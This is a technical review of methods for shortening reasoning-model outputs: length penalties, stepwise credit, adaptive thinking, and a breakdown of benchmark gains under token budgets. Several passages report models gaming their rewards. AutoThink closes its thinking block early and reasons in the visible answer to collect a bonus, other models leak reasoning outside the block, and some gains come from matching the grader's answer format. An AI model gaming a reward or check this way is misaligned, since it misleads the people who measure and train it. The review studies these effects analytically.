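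Arora and Zanette also tried SFT on the shortest correct response to each question, and DPO on pairs of the shortest and longest correct responses. SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 93.3% to 78.2% on MATH-500 and from 55.7% to 20.0% on the AIME. Lorup's result with similar data was much better, so training a model on its own short solutions is not always safe. DPO lowered accuracy less, to 90.6% and 51.3%, but it did not shorten AIME responses.

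### How simple penalties go wrong

A simpler penalty subtracts a fixed amount γ from the reward for each token in a correct response. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, show that this works badly with GRPO's group average. If a share p of the group is right and the correct responses average M tokens, a correct response of L tokens has this advantage before the division:

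advantage = (1 − p) − γ(L − pM)

The formula compares L with pM, when it should compare L with M, the average length of a correct response. This happens because wrong responses bring the average penalty down. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and γ is 0.0001. M is 6,000, but pM is only 1,500. Without a penalty, both correct responses would have an advantage of 0.75. The penalty lowers their advantages to 0.50 and 0.10, so even the shorter one loses a third of its advantage.

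The gap between the two correct responses is 0.40, the same as with the proper comparison, so the error does not change how strongly the model prefers the shorter one. It does weaken the training signal favoring both over a wrong answer, most of all when correct answers are rare. A fixed penalty per token also penalizes responses to hard questions more, because their solutions are longer. At this value of γ, a correct response of 12,000 tokens would score −0.2, below a wrong one.

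Peng and colleagues compare lengths only among correct responses and multiply the length part of the advantage by p, so the length penalty nearly disappears on questions the model rarely solves. Removing this scaling lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 26.5% to 21.9%, but made no real difference on MATH-500. This is fairly good evidence that hard questions need a weaker penalty.

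Accuracy can also fall on easy questions. Peng and colleagues used GRPO with a fixed penalty per token to train DeepScaleR, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5% on the 2025 AIME and from 86.9% to 77.2% on GSM8K, where responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. The training questions all came from competitions, so the shorter answers had carried over to easier problems. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may have contributed by making the length signal strong in every all-correct group, however small the penalty.

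A length penalty is especially harmful when the reasoning has little to cut. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model whose traces on GSM8K averaged only 78 tokens. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token whether or not the answer was right. After 50 steps, traces averaged 29 tokens and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Going by those averages, the reward still rose from 0.15 to 0.21.

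*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) describes how a length penalty can help at first and later do harm. Early in training, the shorter responses in a group were more likely to be correct, so favoring them had little downside. That link weakened as responses got shorter, but the penalty kept favoring the shorter ones. A larger penalty also lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

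Training can even collapse. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), two small models trained stably until they had compressed their traces by a factor of about 1.6. They then began repeating themselves until they hit the 4,096-token cap, and accuracy fell to zero. The paper interprets 1.6 as a limit on how compact reasoning can be, but Arora and Zanette's models compressed their traces well beyond that without collapsing. The reward is a more likely cause, since it did not penalize repetition in wrong answers.

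*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) recommends penalizing length only on questions the model reliably solves, and stopping when accuracy starts a sustained decline. Its penalty counts both the trace and the visible answer, because a model could otherwise avoid it by moving its reasoning into the answer.

### Sparing the useful steps

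All of these penalties apply to the whole response, so they discourage useful steps along with redundant ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to direct the penalty at the steps that contribute least:

1. Divide the trace into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps.
2. After each step, measure the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The increase over the previous step is that step's gain.
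3. If the response is longer than the median correct response, calculate a total penalty from the excess. A response twice the median length has a penalty of 1.
4. Divide the penalty among the steps in proportion to exp(−gain / τ), where a smaller τ protects useful steps more strongly.
5. Reward any step that raises the log-probability above its previous best.

Suppose the addition in the multiples-of-3 trace has a gain of 2 and each of the two rechecks has a gain of 0. With τ at 1 and a total penalty of 1, the addition receives 0.06 of the penalty and each recheck receives 0.47. With the reward from the last step included, the addition scores 1.94 and each recheck scores −0.47.

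Each token then gets the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps. Before a further normalization, the totals are 1.00 for the addition, −0.94 for the first recheck and −0.47 for the second. Useful steps still lose some credit for the redundant text that follows them, but the addition's total stays well above zero here. The method uses these scores only for correct responses and adds them to the ordinary advantage for correctness.

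Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and compared several versions on five mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of 32,768 tokens:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Penalty on the whole trace | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Reward for useful steps, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Same reward, penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
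| Same reward, penalty directed at less useful steps | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Most of the accuracy gain, 4.8 of 5.7 points, appeared without any length penalty. Directing the penalty at less useful steps, instead of spreading it evenly, cut another 25% of tokens at the same average accuracy. This suggests that the method finds text the model doesn't need. But its measure of usefulness is imperfect, because a sensible check that confirms a correct result may have no gain.

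Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, adjusted penalties according to what each part of a trace does, reducing them for text that works out the problem's constraints and increasing them for exact repetition. Responses were 3.13% shorter than with an existing method that penalized individual tokens, and accuracy stayed at 62.07%. The adjustments changed penalties by at most 10%, which may explain the small effect.

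### Where the tokens are saved

If a length penalty teaches a model only to stop once it has the answer, the savings should come from the end of the trace. Huang and colleagues found that in over half of correct responses to MATH-500, models kept going after the first step containing the right answer. DeepScaleR was not substantially better than the model it was trained from, so reinforcement learning for correctness had not fixed the problem.

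In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) measured how a length reward changes this part of the trace. The target length for each question was that of the shortest correct response in the group, or the average length if every response was wrong. Their 7-billion-parameter model received a reward of 2 for a correct answer, minus 1 for every 1,000 tokens above or below the target.

Unlike Arora and Zanette's reward, this one can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the shortest correct response has 1,000 tokens, another correct response with 4,000 tokens scores −1, while a wrong one with 1,500 tokens scores −0.5. Correctness still matters because the target length comes from a correct response whenever the group contains one. When Yi and colleagues used the shortest response as the target in groups with no correct answer, training collapsed within 100 steps.

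The shortest correct response is also an unreliable measure of how much reasoning a model needs. *ExpThink* (2026) reports that the shortest correct responses found during one training run fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000, while the average response fell only from 8,000 to 6,300. The paper concludes that the model could write much shorter solutions than it usually did. However, it used the shortest correct response found so far for each question, and that length cannot rise as the model makes more attempts. A very short correct response may also be lucky.

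On four sets of mathematics problems, Yi and colleagues' model wrote 62% fewer tokens on average and its accuracy rose by 7.1 points. The largest gain was on the AIME, from 36.7% to 53.3%, or five more problems out of 30. They tested with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and the starting model's AIME responses averaged 11,382, so the starting model may have missed some of those five because it reached the limit before finishing.

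For questions that both models answered correctly, another language model found the first sentence containing the right answer. The share of tokens that came after that sentence fell by 15% on AMC problems, 20% on MATH, 17% on OlympiadBench and 19% on Minerva. These are probably percentage points, because the paper's changes in the shares of different kinds of reasoning add up to nearly zero, as percentage-point changes should.

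A poster by Yi and colleagues instead describes the result as 15–20% fewer tokens after the first correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the 62% reduction. If the whole trace had shrunk by 62% and the part after the first correct answer by only 15–20%, that part would have become a larger share of the trace.

How much of the saving this explains depends on how much the starting model wrote after finding the answer. Suppose it wrote 10,000 tokens and the trained model writes 3,800, with the share after the answer falling by 18 percentage points:

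| Starting share after the answer | Tokens saved after the answer | Tokens saved before it | Share of saving left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,544 | 3,656 | 59% |
| 40% | 3,164 | 3,036 | 49% |
| 50% | 3,784 | 2,416 | 39% |

Stopping sooner after the answer would therefore explain roughly 40% to 60% of the saving. These are estimates because the 62% reduction also covers questions that one or both models got wrong. Even so, the model must also have reached its answers in fewer tokens, unless the starting share was much higher than 50%.

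It is less clear which kinds of reasoning the model removed before the answer. On MATH, the language model's labels suggest that checking and self-correction fell by 14.1 percentage points as a share of the trace, while steps that appear in the final solution rose by 15.6. However, these labels are weak evidence because the labeling prompt printed in the paper attaches several definitions to the wrong category names. For example, it defines "Exploring Alternatives" as necessary calculations and planning.

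### SFT, then DPO, then GRPO

In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) combined all three training methods, using each to reduce unneeded checking.

They began by having a language model turn 3,335 traces into graphs that show which steps depend on which. It labeled each step as either progress or review. They then removed review steps that led to fewer than two later steps, along with those in the last 10% of the graph's depth. The average trace went from 6,468 tokens to 4,439, and its review steps from 16.8 to 4.5. Training had three stages:

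1. SFT on the pruned traces.
2. DPO on pairs of correct responses, preferring the one with a smaller share of review steps and fewer tokens.
3. GRPO for 220 steps, with a reward for correct answers that falls as a response grows longer than the shortest correct one in its group.

Only the GRPO stage directly rewards correct answers over wrong ones.

To test whether pruning kept the essential reasoning, Yuan and colleagues gave 1,000 traces to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before any of this training, and asked it for the answers. It was right 98.95% of the time with full traces, 93.70% with pruned ones and 73.60% with traces truncated to the same length as the pruned ones. Pruning clearly preserved accuracy better than truncation, but it still lost about five points, so some of the removed text was useful. A full trace also usually states the answer, so the test partly measures whether the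 shortened trace still contains that statement.

After all three stages, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had risen from 59.72% to 60.95%, and its average length had fallen from 8,134 tokens to 4,660:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.67% | 42.08% | 12,723 | 7,244 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.00% | 31.67% | 12,779 | 6,977 |
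| AMC 2023 | 81.00% | 82.34% | 6,849 | 3,211 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.77% | 59.85% | 5,252 | 3,786 |
| MATH-500 | 89.16% | 88.80% | 3,065 | 2,080 |

Yuan and colleagues also tested the model after each stage of training (SFT, DPO and GRPO). They chart its accuracy and relative length but do not state in the text how much any one stage contributed. Even with exact figures, the effect of the length penalty would be unclear, because they did not include a GRPO run that rewarded only correctness, as Arora and Zanette's control did.

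The average accuracy gain, only 1.23 points, could come entirely from fewer answers being cut off at the token limit. Yuan and colleagues capped responses at 12,000 tokens during GRPO but do not state the limit for testing, which must have been higher than 12,779 tokens, the starting model's average on the 2025 AIME. When Arora and Zanette tested the same starting model, raising the limit from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens increased accuracy from 50.0% to 55.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 92.1% to 93.3% on MATH-500.

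The results by benchmark do not show whether accuracy rose only because the trained model finished more responses. If that were the whole explanation, accuracy should have improved on the 2024 AIME, where responses were among the longest and became 43% shorter, but it fell slightly. The largest gain was on OlympiadBench, where the starting model's responses were much shorter on average. The trained model may still have finished more AIME problems but begun to miss others because it reasoned too little. Checking this would require the number of unfinished responses before and after training, which Yuan and colleagues do not report.

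## Training a model to decide whether to think at all

A model trained with the length penalties in the last section still begins a trace for every question, but a model can also learn to answer at once. To do this, it must decide from the question alone whether to think, whereas a model that stops early has already written some working and perhaps a candidate answer. A model that wrongly skips thinking on a hard question also has no partial work to build on.

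### Giving the model both options

The simplest way to let a model skip thinking is an empty thinking block, which the model opens and immediately closes before answering. Some developers use a special first token that marks the response as short or long, though Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, note that this usually requires adding the token to the model's vocabulary. Others write a prompt that either tells the model to judge the question's complexity before choosing whether to think, or opens the thinking block and lets the model fill or close it. The model makes the choice in all these methods, unlike with trained effort settings, where the user does.

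A reasoning model rarely leaves its thinking block empty, so reinforcement learning would have few direct answers to reward. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts half the training rollouts with an empty block, and the model is not free to choose whether to think until training ends. Researchers then report the thinking rate, the share of responses whose block contains any text.

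### Which examples the model learns from

*Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on one task, in which Qwen3-8B acts as a shopping assistant that must call the right tool, such as a product search, with the right details. The test has 2,510 such calls from synthetic conversations. Switching thinking off without any training gave short responses but much lower accuracy.

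SFT on a mixture of 75% examples with reasoning and 25% without produced a model that thought roughly half the time. It had the highest accuracy and the longest outputs of any method. Plain DPO trained the model to prefer right responses to wrong ones and shorter right responses to longer ones, but the model still thought before every call.

Ge and colleagues then filtered the training examples. For DPO, they sampled six responses to each prompt, half with thinking and half without, and scored them:

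reward = c − α · s · n

Here c is 1 for a correct call and 0 otherwise, s is the share of the six that are correct, and n is the number of sentences of thinking. They kept each pair of responses with probability exp((gap − largest gap) / β). The gap is the difference between the two rewards, and a small β makes the filter strict.

Suppose α is 0.01 and all six responses are right. A direct answer scores 1 and a response with 20 sentences of thinking scores 0.8, so the filter favors pairs that teach the model to skip thinking. Now suppose the three direct answers are wrong and the three responses with thinking are right. The wrong answers score 0, and right responses with 10 and 20 sentences of thinking score 0.95 and 0.90. With β at 1, the filter keeps the pair of right responses 41% of the time. With β at 0.1, it almost never keeps that pair, and the remaining pairs teach the model that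 this question needs thinking.

| Training | Examples kept | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Thinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone, β = 0.1 | not given | 63.8% | 452 | 100% |
| DPO with SFT term, β = 1 | 79% | 84.1% | 237 | 50.6% |
| DPO with SFT term, β = 0.1 | 43% | 89.2% | 88 | 6.1% |
| DPO with SFT term, β near 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 87 | 13.0% |
| DAPO, β = 0.1 | 46% | 88.0% | 82 | 4.2% |
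| DAPO, β = 0.1, weaker length penalty | 46% | 73.4% | 119 | 94.0% |

With the loss unchanged, a stricter filter cut the thinking rate from 51% to 6% and raised accuracy by five points. Training on a tenth of the pairs worked as well as training on any larger share. DPO and DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier, also gave similar results when both used a strict filter. In that sense, the choice of examples mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

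The loss still mattered, because DPO with the same strict filter failed without an SFT term. As in the earlier DPO experiments, training without that term may have made the rejected traces less likely without making the empty block more likely.

I doubt that these models learned much about when to think. The model in the third row of the table averaged 0.94 thinking tokens per call, or about 15 on the few calls where it thought. That is too little thinking to explain its accuracy, so training must have improved its direct answers. The DAPO model in the fifth row wrote about 900 tokens when it thought, which looks more like selective reasoning, but Ge and colleagues do not report whether it thought on the harder calls.

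### A rule for preferring the direct answer

In *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to turn questions into database queries. The model attempted each training question 16 times without reasoning and 16 times with it. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used an answer without reasoning as the example only if all 16 attempts without reasoning were correct. Otherwise they used a correct answer with reasoning, if there was one. This rule favors reasoning, because a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time without reasoning would get all 16 attempts right only 44% of the time.

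They then sampled again from the SFT model and built pairs for DPO:

1. If all 16 direct attempts were right, prefer a direct answer to one with reasoning, even if all 16 attempts with reasoning were right too.
2. Otherwise, prefer a right answer from the more accurate mode to a wrong answer from the other.
3. If the modes tied, prefer a right answer to a wrong one within a randomly chosen mode.

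Only questions with 32 correct attempts produce pairs in which both answers are correct, so only those pairs teach brevity alone. Spider and BIRD, the two benchmarks in the table, both consist of database questions, and BIRD is harder.

| Model | Spider accuracy | Spider tokens | BIRD accuracy | BIRD tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.5% | 33 | 55.8% | 52 |
| Always direct, SFT and DPO | 84.2% | 33 | 57.6% | 55 |
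| Always reasons, SFT only | 84.6% | 236 | 56.9% | 321 |
| Always reasons, SFT and DPO | 69.1% | 234 | 54.0% | 325 |
| Chooses, SFT and DPO | 86.2% | 176 | 58.2% | 265 |

The model that chooses whether to reason used 25% fewer tokens on Spider and 18% fewer on BIRD than a model trained in the same two stages to always reason. DPO had badly damaged the always-reasoning model, so its SFT version is a fairer comparison for accuracy, and the model that chooses beat that version by only 1.6 and 1.3 points. It used about five times as many tokens as always answering directly and scored 2.0 and 0.6 points higher, but the gain on BIRD is about as large as the variation between runs. Judging by the token counts, it still reasoned on roughly 70% to 80% of questions.

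### Thinking rates on easy and hard questions

Jang and colleagues found that their model reasoned more often with each step up in Spider's four levels of difficulty. Given the same open prompt, the untrained model showed the same trend but reasoned much less often. How often the model reasoned therefore already depended partly on difficulty before training, and training mainly made it reason more often overall.

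In *When2Think*, Shim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with a bonus for correct answers. A correct answer given without thinking gets the full bonus. One given after thinking gets exp(−aL/L₀) of it, where L is the response's length, L₀ is a reference model's average length on that question, and a is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate on it. At the average length, a correct answer with thinking therefore gets 41% of the bonus on a question the reference model always solves and 91% on one it solves a tenth of the time.

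On MATH-500, the trained model thought on about 20% of the easiest problems and over 70% of the hardest. Shim and colleagues also tested AdaptThink, an earlier system with the same starting model and a reward that favors direct answers. Accuracy in this table is pass@3:

| Benchmark | When2Think skips | AdaptThink skips | Accuracy before training | When2Think accuracy | AdaptThink accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
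| GSM-Plus (grade school) | 40% | 88% | 79.4% | 85.7% | 83.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 15% | 81% | 58.8% | 62.4% | 58.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 48% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 44.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 37% | 32.0% | 40.0% | 30.7% |

Both models skipped thinking less often on harder benchmarks, but AdaptThink still skipped it on nearly half of the 2024 AIME problems. When2Think never skipped thinking on the AIME, so its improvement there can't have come from skipping. A version trained without any direct answers did about as well.

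The link between difficulty and thinking was much weaker on questions unlike the training data. Shim and colleagues tested When2Think on 1,300 questions from 13 academic subjects. In mathematics, its accuracy fell from 90% on easy questions to 37% on hard ones, but it thought only slightly more often, rising from 64% to 70%, so it skipped thinking on almost a third of the hard questions. In the other subjects, it thought at least 97% of the time on average, even on easy questions. It seems to have learned to skip thinking on certain kinds of mathematics problem more than to judge how hard a question is in general.

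### What a wrong skip costs

Compared with the starting model, AdaptThink's accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.4% on the easiest level of MATH-500 but fell from 71.0% to 65.2% on the hardest. When2Think scored 70.7% on the hardest level, almost the same as the starting model. Much of AdaptThink's loss probably comes from skipping thinking on problems that needed it, but some may come from using fewer tokens when it does think.

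Comparing a model's accuracy with and without thinking does not show whether it chooses well when to think. When2Think was right on 90.5% of the OlympiadBench problems it answered without thinking and 57.5% of those it thought about. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern and treats it as evidence that the model chooses well. But a model that skips thinking on easier questions will show this pattern even if thinking would have helped on many of them. A direct test would make the model think about the questions it had answered without thinking and count how many more it got right. I have not found such a test for any of these systems.

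*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy a model can lose by skipping thinking. It tests Jev, a model that never thinks and makes each decision in a single pass. Jev's accuracy was 99% on items that needed fewer than 250 tokens of thinking and 50% on items that needed more than 4,000, while a different model that did think stayed above 94% throughout. A wrong skip may therefore make almost no difference on a question that needs little thinking but lead to a wrong answer on one that needs a lot, and an average over a mostly easy benchmark will hide this.

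### Reasoning after the block closes

A model can keep reasoning after its thinking block is closed. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, interrupted four reasoning models partway through their traces by inserting the marker that closes the block. Some responses continued reasoning in the visible answer and then produced a second closing marker. With one method of choosing where to interrupt, this happened in 34% of responses from QwQ-32B and 16% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but in about 2% or fewer from the other two models. Words such as "wait" appeared almost entirely before the second marker. The text between the two markers tended to be longer when the interruption had removed more reasoning.

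Koh and colleagues also made each model skip its thinking block completely. These are averages over five benchmarks, and the token counts include both the trace and the answer:

| Model | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy with block skipped | Tokens with thinking | Tokens with block skipped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.7% | 33.1% | 6,404 | 2,138 | 67% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 76.9% | 57.7% | 4,703 | 1,004 | 79% |
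| Qwen3-14B | 83.5% | 67.2% | 6,332 | 2,903 | 54% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.1% | 79.7% | 5,504 | 4,794 | 13% |

By the usual definition, the thinking rate fell from 100% to zero for all four models. QwQ's token use fell by only 13%, because its visible answers grew from 636 tokens to 4,794. It also lost the least accuracy, presumably because it was still reasoning in those answers.

In these experiments the researchers closed the thinking block, and Koh and colleagues saw no second marker when a model closed it unprompted. But models trained to choose whether to think can also keep reasoning after closing the block. Gan and colleagues examined AutoThink, which gives a larger reward for correct answers without thinking. After the first stage of training, the model's "non-thinking" responses to the 2024 AIME averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses. The model could earn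 the extra reward by closing the block first and reasoning afterwards.

To prevent this, Gan and colleagues penalized any direct answer more than twice as long as the visible answers the model gave to the same question after thinking. Direct answers then averaged 837 tokens across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 2,281 for AdaptThink. The model also skipped thinking far less often, on 1.7% of attempts at the 2024 AIME. Its average response on that exam still fell from 16,865 tokens to 8,537, so nearly all of the saving came from shorter thinking.

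The thinking rate can overstate or understate how much computation a model uses, so total tokens are a better measure. AdaptThink skipped thinking on 88% of GSM-Plus problems, yet its responses averaged 716 tokens, more than the starting model's 590.

Training a model only with thinking turned off can also cause it to reason in its answers instead. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with an empty thinking block in every prompt. On three years of AIME problems, accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, but answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200 and contained ten times as many words such as "wait". Before this training, the model scored 74% when allowed to think.

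Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much of the accuracy gain in direct answering depends on this return to thinking. They measured how far training had moved a model's internal activations toward their state during thinking, then moved them back by the same amount while the model answered. Across nine trained versions of three models, this removed 42% to 79% of the gain. Similar changes in a random direction had almost no effect, so the loss is unlikely to come from general damage to the model. Much of the apparent improvement in direct answering was reasoning the model could already do, written outside the thinking block.

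## Splitting an accuracy gain into finishing, reliability and new problems solved

A score under a token budget depends on how often a model finishes and how often it is right when it does. Yang separates these two rates with a short formula and applies it to twenty released models.

### The formulas

Let f be the share of attempts that finish within the budget, and a the share of finished attempts that are right. Because an unfinished attempt counts as wrong, the score is f × a. If training moves f from f₀ to f₁ and a from a₀ to a₁, the score changes by:

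f₁a₁ − f₀a₀ = (f₁ − f₀)a₁ + f₀(a₁ − a₀)

The first term on the right is the part of the change due to finishing, and the second is the part due to reliability. Their sum is exactly the change because f₀a₁ cancels when the terms are multiplied out.

Suppose a starting model finishes 50% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 85% of those right, so its score rises from 40% to 68%. Finishing more attempts in time accounts for 25.5 of the 28 points gained (0.30 × 0.85), and greater reliability on finished attempts accounts for the other 2.5 (0.50 × 0.05).

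Part of this gain depends on both changes. The extra 30% of attempts that finish are correct 85% of the time instead of 80%, which adds 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 points. Yang assigns this cross term to finishing. Assigning it to reliability would give 24 points to finishing and 4 to reliability, and dividing it equally would give 24.75 and 3.25.

The choice of how to assign the cross term matters more when both rates rise a lot. On 75 hard problems from one of Yang's own training runs, the share of attempts that finished rose from 30% to 75%, and the share of those that were right rose from 8% to 28%. Finishing explains 71% of that gain if all of the cross term is counted towards it, 50% if half is, and 29% if none is.

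Reliability can also look worse than it is, because a model that finishes more attempts usually finishes harder problems. Suppose a starting model finishes only the easier half of a test and gets 80% of it right. The trained model finishes everything, still gets 80% of the easier half right, and gets 40% of the harder half. Its accuracy on finished problems is therefore 60%, down from 80%. The formula gives +30 points for finishing and −10 for reliability, even though the trained model is as reliable as before on every problem the starting model finished. Yang therefore also reports matched reliability, which covers only problems that both models finish in at least seven of eight attempts. Matched reliability would be zero in this example.

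Reach measures problems that only one of the two models solves:

reach = (1/n) [Σ s₁(q) over q in U − Σ s₀(q) over q in U′]

Here n is the number of problems, and s₀(q) and s₁(q) are the starting and trained models' scores on problem q. U is the set of problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and U′ is the corresponding set for the trained model. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The trained model averages 15% on the ten problems in U, and the starting model averages 12.5% on the eight in U′. Reach is then 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 points.

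The subtraction corrects for luck, since either model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves. The finishing and reliability terms cover the problems outside U. The reliability term excludes the losses already subtracted in the reach term, so the three terms still add up to the change in score.

### Twenty models at tight budgets

Yang compared twenty models with the reasoning models they were built from. All twenty were trained on competition mathematics with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Eighteen have at most 7 billion parameters, and the other two have 14 and 32 billion. Each model attempted every problem eight times.

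The main tests were MATH-500 and a set of 300 physics problems. Most of the models had seen little physics during reinforcement learning, so the physics results show what carries over to another subject. Physics also leaves more room to improve. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, five of the starting models got 85% to 91% of their finished MATH-500 attempts right, but only 21% to 56% of their finished physics attempts.

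At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models finished between 12% and 65% of their physics attempts and between 56% and 90% of their MATH-500 attempts. Changes in how often attempts finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores (95% interval 77% to 86%). The share was 71% on physics and 92% on MATH-500, where finished attempts are usually right already.

This share sums the absolute values of the finishing and reliability terms, so it describes losses as well as gains. For example, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which had trained with long caps, finished less often at these budgets than their starting models and scored lower.

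A starting model that runs out of tokens might not have known how to solve the problem anyway. To check, Yang used four of the eight attempts to pick out problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher than its starting model. The other four attempts supplied the scores, so that lucky attempts could not inflate the difference. The starting models then tried the same problems with 64,000 tokens:

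| Budget used to choose the problems | Trained model at that budget | Starting model at that budget | Starting model with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 68% | 44% | 80% |
| 8,000 tokens | 65% | 38% | 59% |

The starting models overtook the trained models' score on the problems chosen at 4,000 tokens and closed 21 points of the 27-point gap on those chosen at 8,000. They could solve most of these problems but needed longer to do it. Yang counts the remaining 6 points as reliability.

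### The same models at their training caps

Most of the twenty models had trained with caps well above 8,000 tokens, so Yang also tested each one at about its own training cap. In four cases, the starting model often reached that cap before answering. On physics, these four models gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability (2.1 with matched reliability).

In the other sixteen cases, the starting model already finished 93% to 100% of its attempts. Finishing added only 0.2 points on average, and reliability added 3.2. Reliability rose in all sixteen cases, and also did so on matched problems, although four of the increases on matched problems were small enough to be chance.

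The averages hide large differences between models. These are some of the results on physics, in points except for the share finished:

| Model | Cap tested | Share finished, before and after | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45%, 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16,000 | 82%, 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
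| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94%, 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| AceReason-14B | 32,000 | 99%, 100% | +0.6 | +4.5 | +1.0 | +6.1 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98%, 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Polaris-1.7B | 48,000 | 99%, 90% | −2.7 | +2.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

ProRL v2 gained the most, and all of its gain came from finishing more attempts. Its reliability term is negative because of the harder problems it newly finished, since its matched reliability rose by 2.3 points. Polaris-1.7B scores the same as its starting model, but it finishes less often and is right more often when it does. QuestA's finishing term is small relative to its 17-point fall in finished attempts because it excludes problems in U, which the starting model never solved.

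QuestA and two Polaris models scored below their starting models on physics when limited to 16,000 tokens, but not at the token caps used in their training. Testing below the training cap can therefore make a model that learned to think for longer look worse than it is. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the training cap and reporting how often they finish.

Raising the token budget further reduces finishing's share of the gain, and most of the gain that remains comes from reliability. Across all twenty models, finishing accounted for 45% of the change on physics at the training cap, reliability for 49% and reach for 5%. At the next larger budget, the shares were 28%, 62% and 10%.

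The twenty models come from only seven starting models, and eight of the twenty share the same one, so they are not independent tests. After allowing for this, Yang cannot say whether finishing or reliability contributed more at the training cap across all twenty. For the sixteen whose starting model already finished, reliability contributed 3.3 points more than finishing, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.9.

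### Looking for steps the starting model lacks

A model could become more reliable by learning a step it lacked or by making better use of steps it already had. Yang randomly selected 40 physics problems from those where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got one to four right, and the trained model got more right. A language model compared a correct attempt by the trained model with an incorrect one by the starting model, without labels showing which was which, and identified the step that made the difference. A second reader then searched the starting model's other attempts for that step.

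In 12 of the 40 cases (30%), the two attempts differed only in the form of the answer or its grading, such as a missing unit. Part of the reliability term therefore comes from the model learning to write answers that the grading program accepts. When Yang regraded the answers with a language model, the term fell by about 8%, so this part probably makes up between 8% and 30% of it.

In two more cases, the second reader judged that the step was not decisive. The starting model had written each of the other 26 steps somewhere in its attempts. This is not very surprising, because it had solved each of these problems at least once. But the step also appeared in its wrong attempts in all 26 cases. In 17 of these cases, the model stated the step in its wrong attempts without carrying it through, and in the other nine it used the step correctly but made a mistake elsewhere.

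The trained models were therefore mostly better at following through on an idea the starting model also had. Some people would call that a new ability, and Yang's use of the term "reliability" does not settle whether it is one. A single language model did the reading for each comparison and search, and no person checked what the searches found.

### Problems that only one model solves

Reach was small on every test Yang ran. It was highest at 2.1 points, for one model on 276 competition mathematics problems, and averaged 0.3 points on physics at the training caps.

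Most of the apparent new successes were luck. With 16,000 tokens, trained models solved a physics problem that their starting model had finished eight times and always got wrong in 128 cases, and the reverse happened in 153. Yang took 121 of the trained models' successes and gave the starting model 56 more attempts at each problem, and it solved 87. Another 22 did not hold up when both models tried again, and nine depended on the form of the answer, which left three. Reading 23 more cases at the training caps turned up two others, for a total of five out of 144.

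Eight attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem, so counting the problems solved only after training mostly exaggerates what training added. Subtracting the number solved only before training corrects for this on average, but not for any single problem.

The requirement that all eight attempts finish has the opposite effect. If the starting model never answered a problem correctly but left at least one attempt unfinished, Yang counts any gain on that problem as finishing or reliability. Such problems account for about a tenth of the physics gain where the starting model usually finished within the cap, and about a third where it often did not. Counting them as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach from about 0.1 points to 6.7, but no other model's reach would exceed 2 points.

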